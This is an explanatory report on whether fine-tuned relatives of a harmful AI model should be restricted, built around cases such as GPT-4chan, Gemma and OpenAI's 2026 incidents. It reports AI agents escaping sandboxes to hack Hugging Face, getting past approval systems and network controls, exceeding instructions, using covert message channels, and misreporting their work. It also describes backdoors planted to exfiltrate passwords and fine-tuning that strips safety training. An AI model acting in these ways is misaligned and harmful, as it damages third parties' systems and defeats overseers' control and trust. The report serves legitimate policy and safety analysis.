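# Restricting fine-tuned versions of an AI model after a related model causes harm

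## What are a base model's derivatives, and who controls them?

Few organisations that use AI train a model from scratch. Most take one that a large laboratory has already trained and modify it for uses such as medicine, law or customer service, and many publish the result. A single model can have thousands of modified versions, most of them made by people with no connection to the original developer. When one version causes harm, the original developer, the websites that host the versions and governments have to decide whether to restrict only that version or related versions too. The decision depends largely on how closely the related versions resemble the harmful one and who can withdraw them.

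### The basic terms

A language model is in practice a large file of numbers, called weights, plus fairly ordinary software to run it. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, in the newsletter AI Central, reports that the file for a large model can be several hundred gigabytes. Anyone with a copy of the file and the necessary hardware can run the model.

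A base model is a trained model from which other models are made. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on a much smaller set of data, to change its behaviour or skills. It typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). The organisation that trained the base model is the upstream developer, and anyone who modifies another's model is a downstream developer. Downstream developers range from students to multinationals, and include some people who want a more dangerous model.

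A derivative is any model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or editing its weights. Two derivatives of the same base are sibling models, and the base with all its derivatives is a model family. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps the family of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which consists of the base and 146 derivatives. Only eighteen of these derivatives come directly from the base, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as compressed copies. The makers of the other 128 started from another derivative.

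### How much of the base survives

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Most weights change only slightly, because the training is short and starts from the base model's values, so the derivative keeps the base's structure and most of what it had learned. Small changes can still have large effects. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning cheaply undid a model's safety training while largely preserving its capabilities. Safety training is one of a model's safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent harmful use.

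Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that works only with the base. For a grid of weights *W*, the adapter supplies a correction Δ*W*, stored as the product of two much thinner grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while at a typical setting (rank 16) the two thin grids hold about 131,000 in total, less than 1 per cent as many. According to AI Central, this lets a user adapt a general model to a specialised task in hours on one high-end graphics processor. A developer can also merge the adapter into the base permanently to produce a standalone model. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) does this by addition, *W*(merged) = *W*(base) + Δ*W*.

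Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually siblings, without further training. If *B* is the base and the siblings are *B* + Δ₁ and *B* + Δ₂, their plain average is *B* + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂, which keeps all of the base and half of each sibling's changes. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tested two of the more complex recipes that practitioners also use. With a single reference model, its method correctly identified about 96 to 97 per cent of merges as descendants of the base that the merged models shared. The method cannot recover which models went into a merge, so it cannot show whether the harmful model was one of them.

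Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. The most common form is quantization, which keeps every weight but rounds it to fewer digits. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, a model with 7 billion weights shrinks from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5. The Similarity-Guided experiment used a model of that size and reported a rounding error of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent for each cycle of expanding, merging and compressing again. A quantized copy is so close to its original that restricting only one of them would achieve very little.

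Some people edit a model's weights directly. The best-known example is "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse requests and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 models, according to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

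In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", so the student picks up some of the teacher's behaviour but none of its weights. Whether the student counts as a derivative of the teacher depends partly on the definition. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another's weights, which excludes distillation, while some licences also count models trained on another model's outputs. The student is often built on a different base model. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek distilled its R1 model in January 2025, it fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. Those students share weights with the Qwen or Llama family but take some of their behaviour from R1, so a restriction on "the family" would need to define the term.

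### Who holds the weights

Somebody has to store a derivative's weights, and whoever stores them can switch the derivative off.

The developer of a closed model, or its cloud partner, normally controls the model's fine-tuned versions. A customer uploads training examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer gets a name for calling the new model over the internet. The weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can log and filter requests, cut off a customer or delete the derivative. CBS News partly credits this arrangement for Anthropic's discovery that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic then banned the accounts. This control can also affect customers who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic retired two Claude models, AI Central notes, every application that relied on them had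 to migrate or stop working.

A developer that can see how its model's derivatives are used may still miss a bad one. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service to act on harmful instructions.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, usually from a model hub such as Hugging Face. Once someone has the weights, the upstream developer cannot see how that person fine-tunes or uses them, and cannot disable them. Licences and takedown requests give the developer some leverage, but not technical control. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". That is about right for anyone willing to alter the weights, but it seems too strong for the many people who run a model unmodified, with its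 refusal training in place.

The two arrangements overlap in practice, because many people use open-weight models on rented servers. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, points out that a hosting service that runs models for its users can monitor them much as an application developer can. The upstream developer still can't see that use. Williams and colleagues suggest that a well-intentioned downstream developer that holds the weights may be better able to find and fix the risks of its own changes than one that fine-tunes through a company's interface.

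### How many there are

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models, and over 170,000 of them derive from Qwen, the model line of the Chinese company Alibaba. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported these figures from the hub's autumn survey in *Hugging Face报告* (2026) on 1 December. The hub's previous survey, in August, counted 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, according to Constellation Research. The August survey's ratios imply about 58,000 for Meta, including some 32,000 for the Llama models. Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day.

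These numbers are rough. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026), perhaps because it counts copies on other sites. The hub's figure leaves out derivatives that people keep on their own machines. "Qwen" is also a brand rather than a single base model. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 open models, many of which it trained separately, so the 170,000 derivatives form many families in the strict sense. A fault in the weights of one Qwen model is not automatically a reason to suspect a derivative of another.

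Very few derivatives are widely used. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, the August survey found that 85.6 per cent of all models on the hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. A hub could therefore cover most downloads by acting on a few popular derivatives. This would not necessarily remove most of the danger, because one determined user with an obscure model is enough to cause some harms.

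The upstream developer also doesn't control most of these models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short digest of the August survey, reports 28,531 Qwen models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, of which Qwen's own team had published 54. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. Restricting a Chinese family could therefore mean restricting much of what American companies publish.

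### Where a harm can originate

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an open-weight base model, and a pharmacy chain builds an app around the fine-tuned model to offer its customers an AI assistant. A customer asks the assistant about a painkiller and later dies of an overdose. The harm could have started in the base model, in the fine-tuning, in the app or with the user.

If the base model had learned a wrong rule for converting doses, every derivative that still has the error would be suspect, including ones unrelated to pharmacies. The restriction would then cover the whole family, or the models in it that give medical advice.

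If the error came from the fine-tuning data, the base model and most of the siblings are unaffected. The pharmacy model has to be withdrawn, along with anything others have made from it and any model from a different family that was fine-tuned on the same data. A search by ancestry would miss the models from other families.

If the model worked correctly but the app sent it another customer's age, the product needs to be withdrawn. Restricting the model wouldn't help, because the fault would remain if the chain switched to another model.

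The customer may instead have wanted a lethal dose and got it by posing as a hospital pharmacist. The obvious step is to close that person's account, if they have one. Whether any model should be restricted depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. If the dose is in any reference book, the marginal risk is close to zero. If only this model and its siblings would have provided it, restricting the whole family is again worth considering.

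Different parties can limit harm in different ways. Partnership on AI gives the example of sexual images made of people without their consent. The upstream developer can screen its training data, and downstream developers can add content filters. Hosting services can remove models tailored to produce such images, and app developers can build in detection and reporting. A hosting service may be best able to limit the harm even if it caused none of it.

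Real incidents will often have more than one origin. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards. One could blame the fine-tuning, or a base model whose safeguards weaken so easily. If the base model is at fault, its other fine-tuned versions are also suspect, because their makers probably did something similar, though how often such versions share these weaknesses is an empirical question. Williams and colleagues also found verifiable examples of concrete harm from downstream modification "surprisingly scarce", and suggest that this may be because it is so difficult to prove that the modification caused the harm. Anyone who has to respond quickly will probably have to do so before the origin is known.

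### Three possible responses

The narrowest response is to restrict only the model that caused the harm, by suspending access to it or removing it from model hubs. This is appropriate if the fault arose in fine-tuning, and it does not affect users of the other derivatives. But if the fault lies in the weights that all the derivatives share, another one may cause the next incident.

Restricting every model derived from the same base is the natural response to a fault in that base, and it covers derivatives that nobody has examined yet. But it also withdraws models, possibly thousands, when the only evidence against them is that they share the base. If the weights are open, the restriction can reach copies on hubs and hosted services, but not copies already on people's own machines.

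The remaining option is a temporary hold on the related models while someone assesses the risk of each, based on evidence about that model and not on its ancestry alone. A company that hosts all its customers' fine-tuned models could impose such a hold in an afternoon and lift it model by model. For open-weight models, much depends on the size of the family. Assessors could plausibly get through the 146 derivatives of Granite 3.1 in a few weeks. With Qwen, about 200 new models would arrive each day, so assessors would have to decide early which to assess first and what to do about the rest when the hold expired.

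## What have developers done when one model in a family caused harm?

Developers have usually restricted only the model that caused the harm, or one way of accessing it, and left related models unrestricted. The clearest exception is OpenAI, which shut down a whole family of research models in July 2026 after some of its models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI held the weights and had no customers using those models, so a broad restriction was much easier than it would be for a published model. Few cases are well documented, and in most of them nobody seems to have tested the related models, so these cases are better evidence of what developers find practical than of what works.

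### Two early cases

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, published GPT-4chan. Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI, on more than three years of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racist abuse. Bots running the model then posted about 15,000 messages on the same board in a day. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, first limited access to it and then disabled it because it could be used to generate harmful content on sites that ban bots, which it considered misuse. Hugging Face did not restrict GPT-J or its other derivatives.

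Restricting only GPT-4chan was probably right. The abuse came from the posts used to fine-tune it, and there was no reason to think that the makers of GPT-J's other derivatives had used them. But people had already downloaded copies of GPT-4chan, and the posts stayed public, so anyone could repeat the fine-tuning on a different base model.

In the case of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the suspected fault was in the base model. Runway published this open-weight image generator in October 2022, and other people made thousands of derivatives from it. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion image links gathered from the web. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that hosts stop distributing, where feasible, all models based on Stable Diffusion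 1.5 except those with added safety measures.

Nobody carried out the recommendation in full. Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024 without publicly explaining why, so any link to Thiel's findings is a guess. A mirror of the same weights soon appeared on Hugging Face, and derivatives stayed up there and on other sites. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an earlier version trained on images from the same collection, also stayed up.

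It is also unclear how much a complete removal would have achieved. Thiel thought that the images had probably influenced the model somewhat, but that it could also produce abusive pictures by combining what it had learned about children with what it had learned about adult sexual content. Any image model that has learned about both can do the same, whether or not it is related to this one.

### Gemma

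Gemma is Google's line of open-weight language models. In autumn 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, questioned a Google representative about it at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. According to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), Gemma had made up news articles linking her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to false allegations of child abuse.

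Blackburn then learned how Gemma answered the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" According to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), Gemma's answer was that a state trooper had accused her, during a 1987 campaign for the state senate, of pressuring him to get her prescription drugs, and that their relationship had included non-consensual acts. Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that none of this was true. The campaign took place in 1998, the trooper did not exist, and Gemma's links led to error pages or unrelated articles.

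By 3 November Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models in a browser. It kept Gemma available through its API, which lets developers' software call a model on Google's servers. Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, and that it had never intended the model for this. The removal took away the public's easiest way to ask Gemma about a real person but had very little effect on developers.

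In a second letter to Pichai, dated 19 November, Blackburn (2025) rejected both points in Google's reply to the first. As Blackburn summarised them, all large language models sometimes make things up, and removing Gemma from AI Studio had sufficiently reduced the risk. Blackburn wrote that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, and that nothing stopped them from continuing to deploy and distribute "variations of the same model". Blackburn also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, but this is more plausibly a count of downloads, since one person or automated system can download a model many times.

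Blackburn was right that Google's measure did not affect the copies that developers already held. But Google could also have closed the API, which runs on its own machines, or asked hubs to take copies down, or tried to use the terms of Gemma's licence. It did none of these things, at least publicly.

Whether Google should have restricted Gemma's derivatives depends partly on how many of them make the same error. Blackburn's letter doesn't report tests of any derivatives or specify a version or size of Gemma. A derivative that sorts customer emails into folders might contain the same false associations about Blackburn but never output them. That would be much less concerning than a derivative that answers questions about politicians.

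Blackburn's best evidence that Google could do better was that Gemini, the company's flagship model, did not fabricate an allegation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that the harm was not inherent in the technology. One answer to one question is weak evidence that Gemini avoids such errors in general. Google also runs Gemini on its own servers, where it can add search results and filters that someone who downloads Gemma does not get. Still, the comparison weakens Google's defence of what happened in AI Studio, because Google was running Gemma itself there and could have added filters.

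The letter ends with a much broader demand: "Shut your AI models down completely until you can control them." Google did not do so. Taken literally, this would include Gemini, which Blackburn had just cited as a model that got the answer right. The demand makes more sense as a judgement about the company. If Google released one model without safeguards it already knew how to build, people might reasonably want it to prove that its other models are safe before trusting them. But that would be a reason to inspect all of Google's models, largely regardless of whether they were built from the same model.

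### The models in the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were running as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Some escaped the isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the test. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

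In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the break-in to two models. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of it. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, played a smaller part.

Another internal model took part in separate activity against OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It came from "the same family" as Astra, the company's next planned release, but OpenAI describes it as a distinct model with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The company does not say whether the two share a base model, so "family" may mean something looser here than a base model and the models derived from it.

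OpenAI treated the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol very differently. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, apparently without first testing each of them. It moved the family's checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) into restricted storage and removed the copies researchers had been using. By 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model.

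On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down a little-used checkpoint from the same family that it had missed. Finding this last one took six more days, even though the company was searching for its own models on its own machines. Anyone trying to trace the descendants of a published model would probably do much worse.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol available to customers, arguing that the version it sells has protections that the tested version lacked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a later experiment, the instructions and software that normally surround a model in ChatGPT could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. That is a good reason to treat the tested and commercial versions differently, and the research model had also done far more of the damage. The decision also suited OpenAI commercially, because it kept a model with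 many customers and gave up only the research model, which had none.

Some evidence for restricting the related models emerged only afterwards. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them as training went on. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they did this particularly when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken, and the training sometimes rewarded it. OpenAI also found rare cases in which agents from several of its models had learned during training to pass messages through improvised channels. Other models that went through the same training, including models made from a different base, could have picked up the same behaviors.

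### The pause on later models

OpenAI also restricted models with no known part in the break-in. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each piece of work separately before allowing it to resume. This resembled a temporary hold followed by individual assessment, but OpenAI assessed each model together with its task and surroundings, so the same model could be allowed to do one job and not another.

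The company also paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company did not answer when asked when the slowdown had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), so it is unclear how soon after the incident the pause began.

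OpenAI's new monitoring rules cover every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI trains it by reinforcement learning or tests it with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A capability threshold suits a weakness in the test environment, because any sufficiently capable model could exploit it. Such a threshold would not have helped with Gemma, whose error did not require much capability.

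### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI restricted Astra mainly because of Astra's own test results. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

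OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It said in the same announcement that Astra had taken no part in exploiting Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework already committed the company to pausing development at this threshold. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

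In practice the two matters overlapped. The two-week pause after the break-in covered some of Astra's training, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the company gave both the incident and Astra's capabilities as reasons for slowing down. A model from Astra's family had also acted against OpenAI's own systems. The statement about Astra and Hugging Face is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that no closely related model had misbehaved.

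OpenAI also based a test for other models on the incident. It took the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation the agents had been attempting and placed tempting targets in the surrounding simulated systems. A model could work on the task or try to break into the targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards in customers' versions, tried to break in during 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking assistance, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

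OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra with added protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking capabilities at first.

A score of zero is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and it had put particular effort into training Astra to respect security restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These attacks tamper with software that other people's systems rely on. So a model can get a perfect score on a test based on one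 incident and still do worse than an older model on a related danger.

In late September OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had and had not done, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less "lazy" than before but fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on describing its work to users. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Jain as saying that a model that gives up less easily at obstacles may also be more inclined to exceed its instructions.

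None of these reports links GPT-6.1 Astra to harm outside the company. OpenAI withheld it because of evidence about that version and did not withdraw GPT-6 Astra. It also planned to keep the model's "base architecture" for further reinforcement learning and use it in later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If "base architecture" means the trained base model and not just its design, OpenAI thought the later training had caused the fault and more training could correct it.

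### Two more OpenAI cases

OpenAI has also restricted a single misbehaving model. In July 2026, it described a new model, built for long tasks, that had learned to get around an approval system. Each step looked acceptable, but together they led to something the company would not have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions. The rebuilding included tests based on past incidents.

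OpenAI took broader action after an agent in a training run used the live internet without permission. On 20 September, the agent found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI permanently ended that model's training, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done further security testing. Mint reports that the model responsible was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

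This is the closest recent parallel to restricting a model's relatives after an incident, although OpenAI again chose the other models by capability and did not say how they were related. The different treatment is easy to defend. Any of the other models might have used the same gap, and closing it would remove that danger, but a model that had already looked for a way out would still be a concern.

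Outside pressure may also have contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. It was the company's second pause in three months, and OpenAI expected to need more.

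### The cases compared

| Case | Who acted | What they restricted | What they left | Stated reason | Were relatives tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face | The fine-tuned model | GPT-J and its other derivatives | Misuse to generate harmful content | No known safety test |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Runway | Its own copy of the base | Mirrors, derivatives and version 1.4 | None given publicly | Not as part of the removal |
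| Gemma, 2025 | Google | Access through AI Studio | The API, downloaded copies and derivatives | Non-developers were asking it factual questions | No known test of derivatives; Blackburn cited one answer from Gemini |
| Research model, July 2026 | OpenAI | The model, its family and its derivatives | GPT-5.6 Sol, for customers | Its part in the break-in | Apparently not before the shutdown |
| Latest models, summer 2026 | OpenAI | Some training and tool use | Work that met new security rules | Time to improve security, monitoring and alignment | OpenAI reviewed workloads one by one |
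| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI | Internal work below the new security standard | Work that met the standard; release followed in September | Possible Critical hacking ability | Yes, OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Public release | GPT-6 Astra and further training | Deception and exceeding its authorised scope | OpenAI compared it with its predecessor |
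| Internet access incident, September 2026 | OpenAI | One model permanently, the most capable others temporarily | Less capable models | A gap in network controls | OpenAI planned to test the system before resuming |

The scope of a restriction seems to have depended more on who held the weights than on how dangerous the related models were. For OpenAI, the main drawback of a broad restriction was delay to its own research. Google would have had to persuade or compel hundreds of outside developers to accept one, and many of their products may never have produced a false claim about anyone. The narrow responses to GPT-4chan, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Gemma are therefore weak evidence that anyone thought the related models were safe.

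Anyone could have spent perhaps a day or two downloading a few dozen popular Gemma derivatives and asking each one Blackburn's question, along with similar questions about other politicians. The answers would have shown whether the "variations" in Blackburn's letter were repeating the accusation. Neither Google nor Blackburn appears to have tried this.

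## Does harm by one fine-tuned model show that its siblings are dangerous?

Sometimes it does. Siblings start from the same weights, so many of them are likely to share any fault in those weights. A fault introduced by one developer's fine-tuning usually affects only that developer's model. Dangerous knowledge mostly comes from the base model and survives fine-tuning well, while hidden triggers planted in the base model survive less reliably. Refusals vary so much among siblings that one model's failure to refuse is weak evidence about the rest.

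### Knowledge and capabilities

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for this in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and add that a model's knowledge is difficult to remove. Fine-tuning normally leaves most of the knowledge from pretraining in place.

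Fine-tuning does some damage, though. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested eleven fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, seven from the Llama-3.2-1B family and four from Qwen3-1.7B. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the models scored on average about 9 points out of 100 below the original developer's chat version, with losses ranging from less than 1 point to 17. Some may simply have become worse at answering in the format the tests required. All eleven are also very small, and larger models might lose less.

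Dangerous knowledge can even survive an attempt to suppress it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-8B correctly answered 70.5 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Guessing would give 25 per cent. A well-known suppression method called RMU cut the score to 31.2 per cent. The researchers then tried 26 ways of restoring the knowledge through further training, which raised the score to an average of 64.9 per cent. Part of that increase may be new learning, but a sibling that scores poorly on such a test could still score well after a short training run.

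If one derivative gives a user working instructions for growing a pathogen, and the base model had already learned them, most of its siblings probably retain that knowledge, though they may refuse to provide the instructions. The knowledge could instead have come from the derivative's fine-tuning data, such as a collection of laboratory protocols. An assessor can often find out which by testing the base model.

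Different companies train large models on much of the same public text. An unrelated model of similar ability may therefore contain as much information about the pathogen as a sibling does, but a restriction based on ancestry would not cover it.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests almost never include the trigger, so a backdoor in a popular base model could spread to many derivatives before anyone noticed.

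In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When a model working as an agent read a certain comment in code, it tried to send a file of passwords to an attacker. The attack worked in all 100 tests of each model. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on thousands of harmless coding tasks, as an unsuspecting developer might, and the success rates fell to 8, 20 and 7 per cent. After reinforcement learning on further coding tasks, the rates were 7, 20 and 8 per cent.

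Other experiments also found that backdoors weaken without disappearing. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that common types lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions still worked about 40 per cent of the time after researchers retrained the model to sort news articles. The retrained model sorted them with 91.55 per cent accuracy, against 91.68 per cent for one without the backdoor, so its accuracy would have given its developer no reason to be suspicious.

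A 7 per cent success rate is low, but an attacker who can put the trigger in hundreds of files does not need a high one. Attackers can also prepare a backdoor to withstand fine-tuning. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-weight model, the backdoor still worked 74 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning.

A backdoor in the base model is a good reason to check every sibling. Checking is easy once somebody knows the trigger, but it takes more than a few attempts. A sibling that responds to the trigger 7 per cent of the time has nearly a one-in-four chance of passing twenty tests in a row. If the maker of one derivative planted the backdoor, only models built from that derivative or trained on the same poisoned data are suspect.

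### Biases

A base model probably passes on its biases to its fine-tuned versions much as it passes on its knowledge, because it learns both from the same text. Few studies seem to measure this directly. Most of the relevant experiments examine how fine-tuning changes a model's biases rather than how many of the base model's biases remain.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets that earlier researchers had used to make models misbehave. Before and after fine-tuning, they measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including discrimination, deception and sycophancy, with roughly 400 test items for each. Fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour often differed greatly in which kinds they showed, so a single safety score could easily hide an increase in discrimination.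 For twelve of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models' behaviour hardly changed. Bad answers in the fine-tuning data can evidently change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to rank job applications, and the model marks women down. The bias could come from the text that the base model learned from, or from the company's own past hiring decisions. If the base model also marks women down when it ranks the same applications, other derivatives that judge people, such as loan applicants or tenants, are suspect. If it does not, the hiring data is the more likely cause. This comparison is useful but not conclusive, because a base model may have a bias that appears only in certain tasks.

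### Why refusals are a weak inheritance

After pretraining, developers normally use relatively few examples to teach a model to refuse certain requests. The model learns not to give certain answers, but the knowledge behind them remains. Research that Han and Takahashi review suggests that this training mainly affects how a model begins its reply. When somebody later fine-tunes the model to write code or summarise meetings, that training normally does not reward it for refusing, so it can become less likely to refuse as its weights change.

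In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo a leading commercial model's safety training. Fine-tuning on common harmless datasets also weakened it, though less. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites later work in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged safety training.

How much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends partly on its earlier safety training. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* compared versions of Llama 2 whose safety training used different examples. Refusals weakened more when those examples resembled the later fine-tuning data, and the rate of harmful answers differed by up to 10 percentage points.

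Han and Takahashi's results for derivatives on a model hub are much more mixed than these experiments would suggest. They scored the eleven fine-tuned models on five sets of harmful requests and compared them with the original developers' chat versions. Eight of the eleven were less safe, but only two by more than 6 points out of 100. The Llama derivatives ranged from 14 points less safe to 6 points safer, and the Qwen derivatives from 13 points less safe to 18 points safer. The published average loss for Llama is 4.9 points, but it includes the raw pretrained model, which never had the chat version's safety training. Without that model, the average loss is about 3 points.

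The least safe Llama derivative scored close to that raw model on safety, hacking and general ability. Its makers may have started from the raw model, in which case there were no refusals for fine-tuning to remove. Two derivatives in the same family can therefore have very different safeguards even if nobody has done anything wrong.

A model's purpose was a poor guide to its safety. A Qwen derivative for coding lost 13 points, while a Llama derivative for coding lost 3. A Llama derivative edited to stop it refusing lost only 2. The Qwen derivative that gained 18 points had been fine-tuned for calling other software. It also scored 30 points worse on answering harmless requests, so refusing too much probably explains much of its apparent safety. Han and Takahashi also compared the models' internal patterns for refusing. Some derivatives whose patterns closely matched the original's had still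 become much worse overall.

These models are very small, and Han and Takahashi deliberately included some unsafe ones and favoured well-documented ones, so the percentages would not carry over to a hub as a whole. Measured safety also depends on the test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems was clearly safer than the model it started from on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

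If one fine-tuned model fails to refuse harmful requests, a sibling's refusals are probably somewhat weaker than the original model's, though they could be much weaker or even stronger. That would justify testing the sibling but would be a poor reason to withdraw it.

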